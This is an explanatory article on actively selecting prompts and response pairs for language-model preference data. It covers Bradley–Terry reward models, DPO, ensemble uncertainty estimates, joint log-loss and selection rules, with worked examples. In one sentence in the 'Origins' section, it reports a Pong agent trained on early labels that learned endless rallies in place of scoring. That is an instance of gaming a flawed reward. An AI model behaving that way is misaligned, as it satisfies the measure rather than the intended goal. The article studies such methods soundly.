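# Active selection of prompts and responses for language-model preference data

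## How preference data is collected and what can be selected

Preference data consists of comparisons between texts. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, both written by language models, and says which response is better. Developers use these comparisons to tune a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text, most often through a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Active selection means choosing which comparisons to have annotated, usually using the model being trained.

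Choosing which comparisons to collect is useful because they are expensive, while prompts are plentiful and a model can write another response in seconds. Each comparison takes an annotator's time, and Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the expense is greatest in expert fields and in languages with little training data.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that it is good to check a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's response, but the record doesn't show whether the reason was the correct name, the caution or the extra length. Developers accept this limited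 information because, as Liu and colleagues note, people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one from scratch.

A query is a prompt with two responses for an annotator to compare, and the annotator's answer is a label. The annotator can be a person, but in much of the research it is a judge model (a language model instructed to compare or grade responses) or a simulator that computes an answer.

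### From labels to a trained model

A label is a choice between two texts, while training needs something to calculate with. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

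Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, the annotator has a 50% chance of preferring $y_1$. The chance rises to 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, 88% if 2 points higher and 95% if 3 points higher, so the annotator sometimes prefers the response with the lower score.

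Nobody observes the scores themselves. A reward model is a network that estimates them from labels. Developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its last layer and adding a small component, called a head, that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network's parameters, $\phi$, to minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

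Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled queries, $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. A query adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Training therefore adjusts the reward model mostly in response to pairs that it ordered wrongly by a wide margin.

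The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change it. Labels therefore determine how far apart those scores are, but they don't put the scores of different prompts on a common scale. A rule that selected prompts because their responses had low scores would rely on values that the data only partly determine.

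In the classic form of RLHF, a reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The model $\pi^*$ that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

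$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

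The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a query share it, and it drops out as soon as one score is subtracted from the other, which is all that Bradley–Terry requires. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model's own parameters, $\theta$, on the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

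This is the reward-model loss again with a different quantity in the place of the score. That quantity, $\hat r_\theta$, is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.2$, doubling a response's probability adds about 0.14 to its implicit reward. If training doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the other's, the difference between their rewards is about 0.28, and the model's predicted probability of that preference rises from 50% to 57%. DPO therefore lets a developer score any pair of responses without training another network, and several selection rules use these scores.

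### The selection loop

The standard practice is to take a prompt, sample two responses from the language model, and send them to the annotator. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) calls this passive exploration. Active exploration adds a step between sampling and annotation that decides what to send. Implementations differ, but most follow the same loop.

1. Draw prompts from the stock, usually at random.
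2. Generate two or more responses to each prompt, with the model in training or with a set of other models.
3. Score the possible queries with a selection rule, a formula computed from the current model's outputs. (The literature calls it an acquisition function.)
4. Pick a batch of queries on the strength of those scores.
5. Send the batch to the annotator and collect the labels.
6. Update the reward model or, under DPO, the language model itself.
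7. Go back to step 1 with the updated model, until the budget for labels runs out.

The ratio of responses to prompts varies widely. Dwaracherla and colleagues take 32 prompts at a time and generate 100 responses to each, from which the rule picks two. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a later study also from Google DeepMind, uses 64 prompts with 16 responses each. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) generates only two responses per prompt, but does so for thousands of prompts and sends the 128 most promising pairs for labelling. Melikidze and colleagues collect one response to each prompt from each of 30 open models and have one pair labelled for every prompt.

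| Study | Candidates in a round | Labels in a round | What the rule picks | Responses generated per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 32 prompts, 100 responses each | 32 | the pair | 100 |
| Asghari and colleagues | 64 prompts, 16 responses each | 64 | the pair | 16 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 128 | the prompts | 32 or about 63 |
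| Melikidze and colleagues | a batch of prompts, 30 responses each | one per prompt | the pair | 30 |

The last column is calculated by dividing values in the other columns. Passive collection needs two responses per label, so each of these loops generates at least eight times as many responses per label. The extra generation is worthwhile only if labels are expensive enough.

Updating the model in step 6 also takes compute. Muldrew and colleagues reset the model to its starting point in every round and retrain it on all the labels so far. This allows a clean comparison between selection rules, but it assumes that labels cost more than retraining. Asghari and colleagues instead adjust the model slightly after each batch of 64, which keeps the responses on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model.

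### Three choices, and when each is possible

The loop leaves room for choosing the prompts, the two responses for each prompt, and the make-up of the batch.

Prompts are the only thing a developer can select before any responses exist. A rule can filter them by topic, length or similarity to prompts that already have labels. Waiting for the responses allows a better-informed choice, because the rule can then score the actual query, but the developer will have generated responses to prompts that it discards. Muldrew and colleagues combined the two approaches. They first ranked a larger set of prompts by the language model's entropy, a measure of how widely its probability is spread over different responses, then generated pairs for scoring only from the top-ranked prompts. This saves less computation than it seems to, because they estimated each prompt's entropy from eight sampled responses.

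A developer can choose which pair of responses to compare only after the responses have been generated. Four responses make 6 possible pairs, 16 make 120, and 100 make 4,950. The developer can choose beforehand which models will generate the responses. Melikidze and colleagues suggest this as a next step, because generating responses from 30 models for every prompt takes so much computation.

A rule that ranks queries one by one and takes the top 128 may produce a batch with many versions of the same question, and a second label on a question usually adds less information than the first. A developer can spread prompts over subjects in advance, but needs the responses to tell whether two queries compare the same kinds of response. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most methods pick queries without coordinating them,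 because choosing a set jointly is computationally intractable.

Few experiments involve all three choices. Dwaracherla et al. draw prompts uniformly at random, and both Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. leave prompt selection to future work.

### An example with four responses

Suppose a language model has written four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt. The reward model is an ensemble of three heads that share one underlying network but differ slightly after training. Each head scores each response.

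| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Head 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Head 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | −1.0 |

Head 1 ranks A first, head 2 ranks B first and head 3 ranks C first. All three rank D last. There are six possible pairs to query. If the budget covers only one label, a developer might reasonably choose the pair on which the heads differ most, the pair closest to a tie, or the pair with the widest difference in score. Each criterion selects a different pair, and the table doesn't show which criterion is right.

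### Uncertainty that labels can remove, and noise that they cannot

For the pair A and C, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores from heads 1, 2 and 3 into 82%, 65% and 29% chances that A wins, which average about 58%. At least two of these heads are wrong, and labels on similar pairs would show which. This is epistemic uncertainty. A different ensemble could have the same average with every head giving 58%. Those heads may all be right, in which case the two responses are close in quality, annotators split 58 to 42, and a hundred more labels would only confirm the split. The remaining doubt about any single label is then annotator noise, which selection cannot remove.

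The unpredictability of a label is a natural measure of uncertainty, but it mixes randomness in people's answers with uncertainty that more data could reduce. A developer who asks about the least predictable labels will collect ties. Kaufmann and colleagues criticize rules based on the average entropy of an ensemble's predictions because they select the queries whose answers should be most random, which are also the hardest for a person to answer. Disagreement between heads is a better guide to how much a model could learn from more labels, to the extent that the heads were built to differ where data is lacking.

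Noise has several sources. An annotator may make a mistake, or may answer differently on another day. Annotators also differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues stress, but the standard Bradley–Terry formula uses the same scores $r(x,y)$ for every annotator. Disagreement over values persists, and averaging it away means deciding whose preferences count.

Some noise in the labels is useful. If an annotator always picked the better response, the labels would show which of two responses was better but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weaker response wins more often when the two are closer in quality, so the rate of upsets helps estimate the gap between them. Kaufmann and colleagues also make this point.

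### The predicted margin and the quality gap

The predicted margin also differs from the quality gap. The predicted margin is the absolute difference between the scores a model gives two responses before anyone has labelled them. In the table of four responses, the mean scores give a predicted margin of 0.3 for A and B and 2.8 for B and D. The quality gap is the difference in quality according to the annotator. Melikidze and colleagues have a judge model grade each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. If two responses averaged 4.5 and 2.0, the quality gap would be 2.5, regardless of the margin the reward model had predicted.

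A selection rule can use only the predicted preference, which can be badly wrong. Muldrew and colleagues used the implicit reward to choose pairs with a large predicted margin, then compared the predictions with the labels. The model had ordered many of these pairs wrongly with high confidence. Early in training, the margin may carry no information. At the first step of DPO, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards and margins are zero. Consistent with this, Muldrew and colleagues saw no discernible difference between their selection rules and random choice after the first 128 labels.

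"Choose pairs that are far apart" can therefore refer to pairs that the current model scores far apart or pairs that the annotator will judge to be far apart. These are the same pairs only to the extent that the model's scores are accurate.

### Who gives the labels in experiments

Most experiments on selection use no human annotators, partly because they need so many labels. Muldrew and colleagues compared four selection methods on two tasks and repeated every run with nine random seeds. Each run needed fresh labels, because the responses came from the latest version of the model and no existing dataset contained them. They judged human labelling impractical on that scale and used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge model. They first tested it by giving 50 pairs twice to both GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. GPT-4 repeated its own choice more than 90% of the time, GPT-3.5 only about 60%. They also cite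 evidence from Rafailov and colleagues that on summaries GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, or more often. Melikidze and colleagues chose a judge model for scale and reproducibility, and say that they do not mean to replace human judgments altogether. Human annotators cause delays, vary in reliability and need a suitable interface, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this is why so many studies simulate feedback.

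The two Google DeepMind studies replace the annotator with a simulator that uses a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward model scores both responses in a query. The simulator converts the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and draws the label at random with that probability, so the labels have exactly the kind of noise that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. The simulator is built on a much larger language model than the one being trained. Asghari and colleagues want its choices to be more complex than the smaller model can represent, in the hope that results will carry over to people. Whether they do needs separate examination.

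### Origins

The idea is much older than language models. In pool-based active learning, a program chooses which examples from a large unlabelled pool a person should label. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) described a version for sorting news articles. A person labels some examples, a classifier is fitted to them and selects examples whose category is unclear, the person labels those, and the process repeats. On the paper's task, this cut the number of examples a person had to label by as much as 500-fold.

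*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to comparisons and neural reward models, though not yet to text. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the clip in which better things happened. The researchers fitted three reward models with a Bradley–Terry loss and assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. To choose queries, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each reward model to predict the winner, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

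Christiano and colleagues also tested whether choosing queries by disagreement helped. In one ablation, they picked queries uniformly at random and left the rest of the method unchanged. The labels came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They used 700 labels per robot task, averaging results over five runs, and 5,500 per Atari game, averaging over three. They published learning curves for each task but no overall figure for labels saved. They considered the results mixed, and wrote that in some tasks choosing by disagreement "actually impairs performance". They called the measure a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the final behaviour.

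Another ablation showed that collecting labels throughout training clearly mattered. When all the labels came from the beginning, performance was poor, and in Pong the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. The benefit of choosing labels by disagreement was less clear. There was also little financial reason to do it, because 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Kaufmann and colleagues report that rules based on uncertainty have since often beaten random choice in experiments, but that random choice has done about as well in some, and that it is still unclear which rule suits which task.

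## Measuring what a reward model does not know

Training several complete reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, takes a lot of compute when they are large language models, because each can have billions of parameters. Much of the later work therefore uses one language model for the whole ensemble and duplicates only the head.

### An ensemble of heads on one language model

When a language model processes a prompt and a response, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, called features, which the head turns into a score. Dwaracherla and colleagues put ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on top of Google's Gemini Nano. They froze the language model, so training changed only the heads. Each response goes through the language model once, so producing ten scores takes little more computation than producing one.

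*RewardUQ*, a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, takes the mean of the $K$ heads' scores as the estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

In the earlier example with three heads, response C had scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 2.4, which give an estimate of 1.1 and an uncertainty of about 1.1. Response D had an estimate of −1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The uncertainty is higher for C because one head scored it much higher than the other two did, while all three gave D similarly low scores.

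This formula can mislead, because labels determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If head 3 added 5 to each of its scores, the uncertainty about response A would rise from 0.5 to 2.9, although every predicted preference would stay the same. *RewardUQ* deals with this by adding a penalty to the loss that pulls scores towards zero. Another solution is to measure the spread of the predicted preferences, because a constant added to all of a head's scores does not change them. For A against C, the three heads' predictions have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Both Google DeepMind studies include a selection rule that uses the variance of these probabilities.

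### Keeping the heads from agreeing too soon

All the heads take the same features and learn from the same labels. They start from different random weights, but nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss keeps them different where there are no labels, so they can give similar scores to a kind of response that no annotator has judged.

One common remedy, bootstrapping, trains each head on its own random sample of the labels. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that bootstrapping can only produce uncertainty already present in the data. If a program has only observed rewards of zero, every sample of its observations contains only zeros, and all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere.

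Their solution was to give each member a second network, called a prior network, whose random weights never change. The member's output is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network to make the sum fit the data. Suppose labels imply that one response scores 0.5 above another. A member whose prior network puts the difference at 1.0 learns a correction of −0.5, while a member whose prior network puts it at −1.0 learns a correction of +1.5. Both now predict 0.5. For responses unlike any in the labelled data, training doesn't make the corrections cancel the prior networks, so the members still disagree, and that disagreement shows where labels are missing.

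Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data) when suitable noise is added to the data. No such proof exists for deep networks, but *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found in tests on synthetic data that prior networks were crucial to good uncertainty estimates from ensembles.

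Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simpler method. They penalized each head for moving away from its random initial weights, and reduced the penalty as labels accumulated so that the data gradually outweighed the random start.

### Epistemic neural networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general description that covers ensembles and other designs. An epistemic neural network has an extra input, $z$, called the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A reward model with this input outputs $r(x,y,z)$. The index carries no information about the text. Each value of $z$ selects one reward function that is plausible given the labels so far, and if the score varies with $z$, more labels might reduce that variation. In an ensemble of ten heads, $z$ is a number from 1 to 10 that picks the head.

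The index can also be a list of random numbers. In the epinet, which the same paper introduced, a single small network takes the large network's features and this list as input, and adds its output to the ordinary prediction. The epinet can produce any number of variants without a separate head for each.

Asghari and colleagues (2026) built their reward model as an epistemic neural network, with 100 pairs of heads on a Gemma language model of about nine billion parameters. Each pair has a fixed prior network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a trained network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the sum of their outputs is the pair's score. For $z=0$, the model instead uses a separate head that gives its best single estimate. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the parameter count.

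After each batch of labels, the single-estimate head and the language model beneath it train together. The 100 trained heads then learn from the same labels with the language model frozen, so they don't affect the features they use. The prior networks' weights stay fixed, but their inputs shift as the language model changes, so their scores for a given text can change too.

### Other ways to estimate the uncertainty

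The most direct alternative is to fine-tune a complete reward model for each ensemble member, with different random seeds and perhaps different samples of the labels. The members can then learn different features, but the compute required grows in proportion to their number.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the language model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, throughout the network. Ensemble members share the original weights, but each has its own adapter and head. This takes less memory than storing a full model for each member, but each response must go through the language model once per adapter.

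Dropout estimates uncertainty from a single trained network by switching off some of its units at random. Each random pattern, or mask, gives a slightly different output, and the spread over many masks serves as the estimate. With DPO, the masks produce a range of implicit rewards. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer raised a basic objection to dropout with a fixed rate. Uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates, but training on many copies of the same dataset yields the same spread as training on one.

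The Laplace approximation needs no ensemble. It usually applies to a linear head, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the best weights, and the approximation places a Gaussian distribution around them, which is narrow in the directions where a small change would fit the labels much worse. *RewardUQ* uses a simplified version. Write $h$ for the features of a response, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ for those of the winner and loser in a labelled query:

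$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\mathcal{D}} (h_w - h_l)(h_w - h_l)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets how uncertain the model is before it has any labels. Take $\lambda = 0.01$ and a response with a value of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. If 100 labelled pairs have differed by 1 on that feature alone, the uncertainty is about 0.1. If no labelled pair has ever differed on it, the uncertainty is 10. The full approximation gives more weight to pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50%. Without those weights, the uncertainty depends on which pairs the annotator compared but not on the answers. (Some methods for DPO build a similar matrix from gradients instead of features.)

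| Method | What varies | Number used in *RewardUQ* | Passes through the trained language model per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | the heads | 20 heads | 1 |
| LoRA ensemble | the adapters and heads | 8 adapters | 8 |
| Dropout with DPO | the units switched off before the output layer | 20 masks | 1 |
| Laplace approximation | the weights of a linear head, by formula | 1 head | 1 |

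A reward model can also output a range of scores for each response, but that range may represent annotator noise rather than epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately. They estimated noise with a head that predicts a distribution of scores, and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several such models.

### Testing the estimates with joint predictions

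The usual test of a predictive model is its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label. Log-loss computed on one label at a time is called marginal log-loss, and it can't show whether a model distinguishes noise in the labels from its own ignorance. Suppose two ensembles both predict a 50% chance that response A beats response B. In the first, every head predicts 50%, while in the second, half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%. Both ensembles have the same marginal log-loss, whatever the label.

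They differ in what they predict about several labels together. To find an ensemble's joint prediction for labels $c_1, \dots, c_\tau$ on queries $q_1, \dots, q_\tau$, multiply the probabilities within each head and then average over the heads:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} P_k(c_t \mid q_t)$$

The joint log-loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With ten annotators labelling the same query, the two ensembles score as follows (lower is better):

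| Labels | United ensemble | Divided ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| One label, either way | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ten labels, all for A | 6.93 | 1.75 |
| Ten labels, five for each | 6.93 | 12.04 |

The divided ensemble does much better if the annotators agree, because its heads together gave some probability to a clear answer. It does much worse if the annotators are evenly split. Joint log-loss therefore penalizes a model for confusing ignorance with noise, in either direction. Osband and colleagues proved that a model can have a small marginal log-loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small expected joint log-loss guarantees near-optimal decisions.

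The choice of test queries matters because two queries drawn at random usually have so little to do with each other that a label on one barely changes the prediction for the other. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that, in a simple logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even joint predictions of 10,000 labels failed to separate the best possible predictor from an uninformed one by a factor of two.

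Their solution, dyadic sampling, draws two inputs at random, then fills a batch of, say, ten by repeatedly choosing between them. The repeats test whether the model would learn from a label. Using two inputs instead of one exposes a model that wrongly treats all inputs as related. The test is a heuristic, and a model can do well on it but poorly on larger sets. In the researchers' tests on real datasets, methods with similar marginal log-losses after tuning differed considerably in their joint predictions.

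Dwaracherla and colleagues ran this test on reward models. They trained an ordinary single-head model and their ten-head ensemble on 40,000 queries each, with labels from their simulator. The marginal log-losses were similar, but the ensemble's joint log-loss was much better. They show these results only as plots. Noise helps explain why we can learn so little from single labels. The simulator gave the same answer twice to a query only about 62% of the time on average, which is what a 75–25 split between the responses would produce.

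The researchers describe the result as a sanity check, which seems right, because a model with one head must treat labels as independent and is therefore easy to beat on joint predictions. The test shows that disagreement within the ensemble is informative, but it doesn't measure how often the heads agree on a wrong answer. The performance of the researchers' best selection rule levelled off at around ten heads.

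### An early negative result

The first attempt to use such uncertainty to select human feedback for language models failed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started each ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized linear layer and fine-tuned the entire network. They trained each member on a different random half of the labels. Their main model had 417 million parameters.

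The data came from an existing set of 92,858 human-labelled comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers hid the labels and used each selection rule to choose 4,096 to reveal, picking one comparison at a time from 16 drawn at random. One rule picked the comparison with the prediction closest to 50%, another picked the one with the largest variance across the ensemble, and a third followed one randomly chosen member of the ensemble. Over five random seeds, none did significantly better than picking at random.

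To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were the problem, they trained one reward model on the full dataset and used it to simulate labels. They then knew the true probability behind every label and could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that variance ranked the queries in exactly the order of their errors. The best ensemble's variance explained only 13% of the variation in error.

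Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave one summary a 70% chance of winning, that summary won about 70% of the time. The ensemble gave a realistic estimate of its overall error rate but was a poor guide to where more labels would help.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, so there may be a trade-off between learning efficiently and estimating uncertainty well. They also acknowledged that summarization is a narrow task on which random selection may be hard to beat, and that their selection rules could pick only from existing pairs, which may have limited the benefit.

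Later that year, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) reported success on a different kind of task, text classification. With an epinet added to the language model BERT, active selection halved the number of labels needed on a standard set of these tasks.

The Google DeepMind results are harder to reconcile with Gleave and Irving's explanation. Dwaracherla and colleagues' heads share every layer of a frozen language model, so they have even more in common, yet selection with them worked well. But a penalty kept those heads different from one another, the selection rule chose from 100 new responses to each prompt, and the labels came from a simulator that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

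### Comparing methods on newer models

*RewardUQ* tests the four methods in the earlier table on much larger models. The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

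Their main metric uses an interval around each score, such as the estimate plus or minus two standard deviations. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. In the earlier example, A's interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and D's from −1.4 to −0.6, so the prediction that A is better than D is confident. C's interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.4 and overlaps with A's, so the prediction for A and C is not confident.

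The ranking score rewards confident predictions that are correct and penalizes confident ones that are wrong. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of those that are confident:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and 20 wrong, and is confident on 48 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Its score is 48/84 − 4/36, or about 0.46 out of a maximum of 1.

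The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better with the Skywork models. With general-purpose models, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also adapt the language model. The researchers conclude that most earlier work could have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. Such a model exists only if somebody has already paid for a very large set of preference labels, so it may be least available in the expert fields and languages where new labels cost most.

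Calibration was similar across methods. For the two models the researchers examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The upper and lower bounds missed by less than 1 point on average, but this is a weak test by itself because very wide bounds would always pass. The ranking score improved less and less as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

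*RewardUQ* doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because it scores each comparison separately, without testing joint predictions, and doesn't use the estimates to select labels. It suggests that the quality of the features under the heads could account for some of the differences between studies.

### Mistakes that all the heads share

Disagreement can reveal only errors that the ensemble members don't share. Suppose a language model's features contain little information about whether a citation is real. All the heads that use those features may then give the same high score to a response with a convincing fake citation. Adding more heads wouldn't help, because the information is missing from their input.

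*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured this problem for models that predict the next piece of a text. It split the average ensemble member's avoidable error into a visible part, which disappears when the members' predictions are pooled, and an invisible part, which remains. In fits to several families of public models, making the models ten times larger reduced the visible part by about 24–37% and the invisible part by about 42–53%. Disagreement therefore reveals a growing share of the avoidable error as models grow, although the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is unavoidable.

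Those ensembles mostly consisted of models trained separately from the start. Members that share part of their training disagree much less. In smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, members that separated halfway through training lost about 63% of the disagreement. The fitted formula predicts a loss of about 82% for members that share the first 90% of training. Pairs of LoRA adapters disagreed two to four times less than fully trained copies that separated at the same point. These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion, but the percentages may not carry over to reward models, because a reward head starts from random weights and learns a new task.

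Forcing the ensemble members to disagree isn't a solution by itself. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement during training, the members disagreed more, but each became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them. Dwaracherla and colleagues likewise had to tune how much their heads differed at the start of training.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem for active selection. If a rule selects only queries on which the heads disagree, the annotator never sees the fake citation and so cannot correct the mistake. Randomly chosen queries would occasionally include a fake citation.

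## Choosing two responses by reward uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate saves labels only if a rule uses it to choose queries. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four rules for picking two of the responses to a prompt. Infomax and double Thompson sampling use uncertainty, but passive sampling and Boltzmann sampling do not.

### The four rules

The standard practice, passive sampling, is to draw one response from the language model and then keep sampling until a different one comes up. The reward model does not influence the query.

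Boltzmann sampling favours responses that an ordinary reward model, with a single head, scores highly:

1. Sample $N$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_N$.
2. Score each response and give it the probability $q_n$ below.
3. Draw two different responses with these probabilities.

$$q_n = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\,r(x,y_k)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the scores affect the choice. At a very high temperature, all the responses have almost the same probability, so the rule amounts to passive sampling. At a temperature near zero, the rule nearly always picks the two responses with the highest scores.

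Infomax looks for the pair on which an ensemble's predictions vary most:

1. Sample $N$ responses.
2. Draw $M$ heads from the ensemble, or use all of them.
3. For every pair of responses and every head $m$, compute the Bradley–Terry probability $P_m(y_i \succ y_j)$ that the annotator will prefer $y_i$.
4. For every pair, compute the sample variance of these $M$ probabilities.
5. Pick the pair with the largest variance.

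$$(i^*,j^*) = \arg\max_{i,j}\; \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(P_m(y_i \succ y_j) - \bar P(y_i \succ y_j)\big)^2$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average over the heads. (The algorithm as printed in the 2024 paper leaves out the exponentials in step 3, which would give meaningless values for negative scores. The paper's loss function includes them.)

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. To choose among options of uncertain value, draw one plausible set of values at random and take the option that is best under it. Each option then comes up as often as it is plausibly the best. Huasen Wu and Xin Liu adapted the idea to comparisons in 2016 by doing it twice:

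1. Sample $N$ responses.
2. Draw a head at random. The response that it scores highest is the first in the query.
3. Draw another head at random. The response that it scores highest is the second.
4. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 3. After $K$ failed attempts, pick the second response uniformly at random.

### The rules applied to four responses

In the earlier example, three heads scored responses A, B, C and D. Each head's scores imply a probability that the first response in a pair will win:

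| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 23% | 52% | 0.031 |
| A against C | 82% | 65% | 29% | 0.073 |
| B against C | 79% | 86% | 27% | 0.103 |
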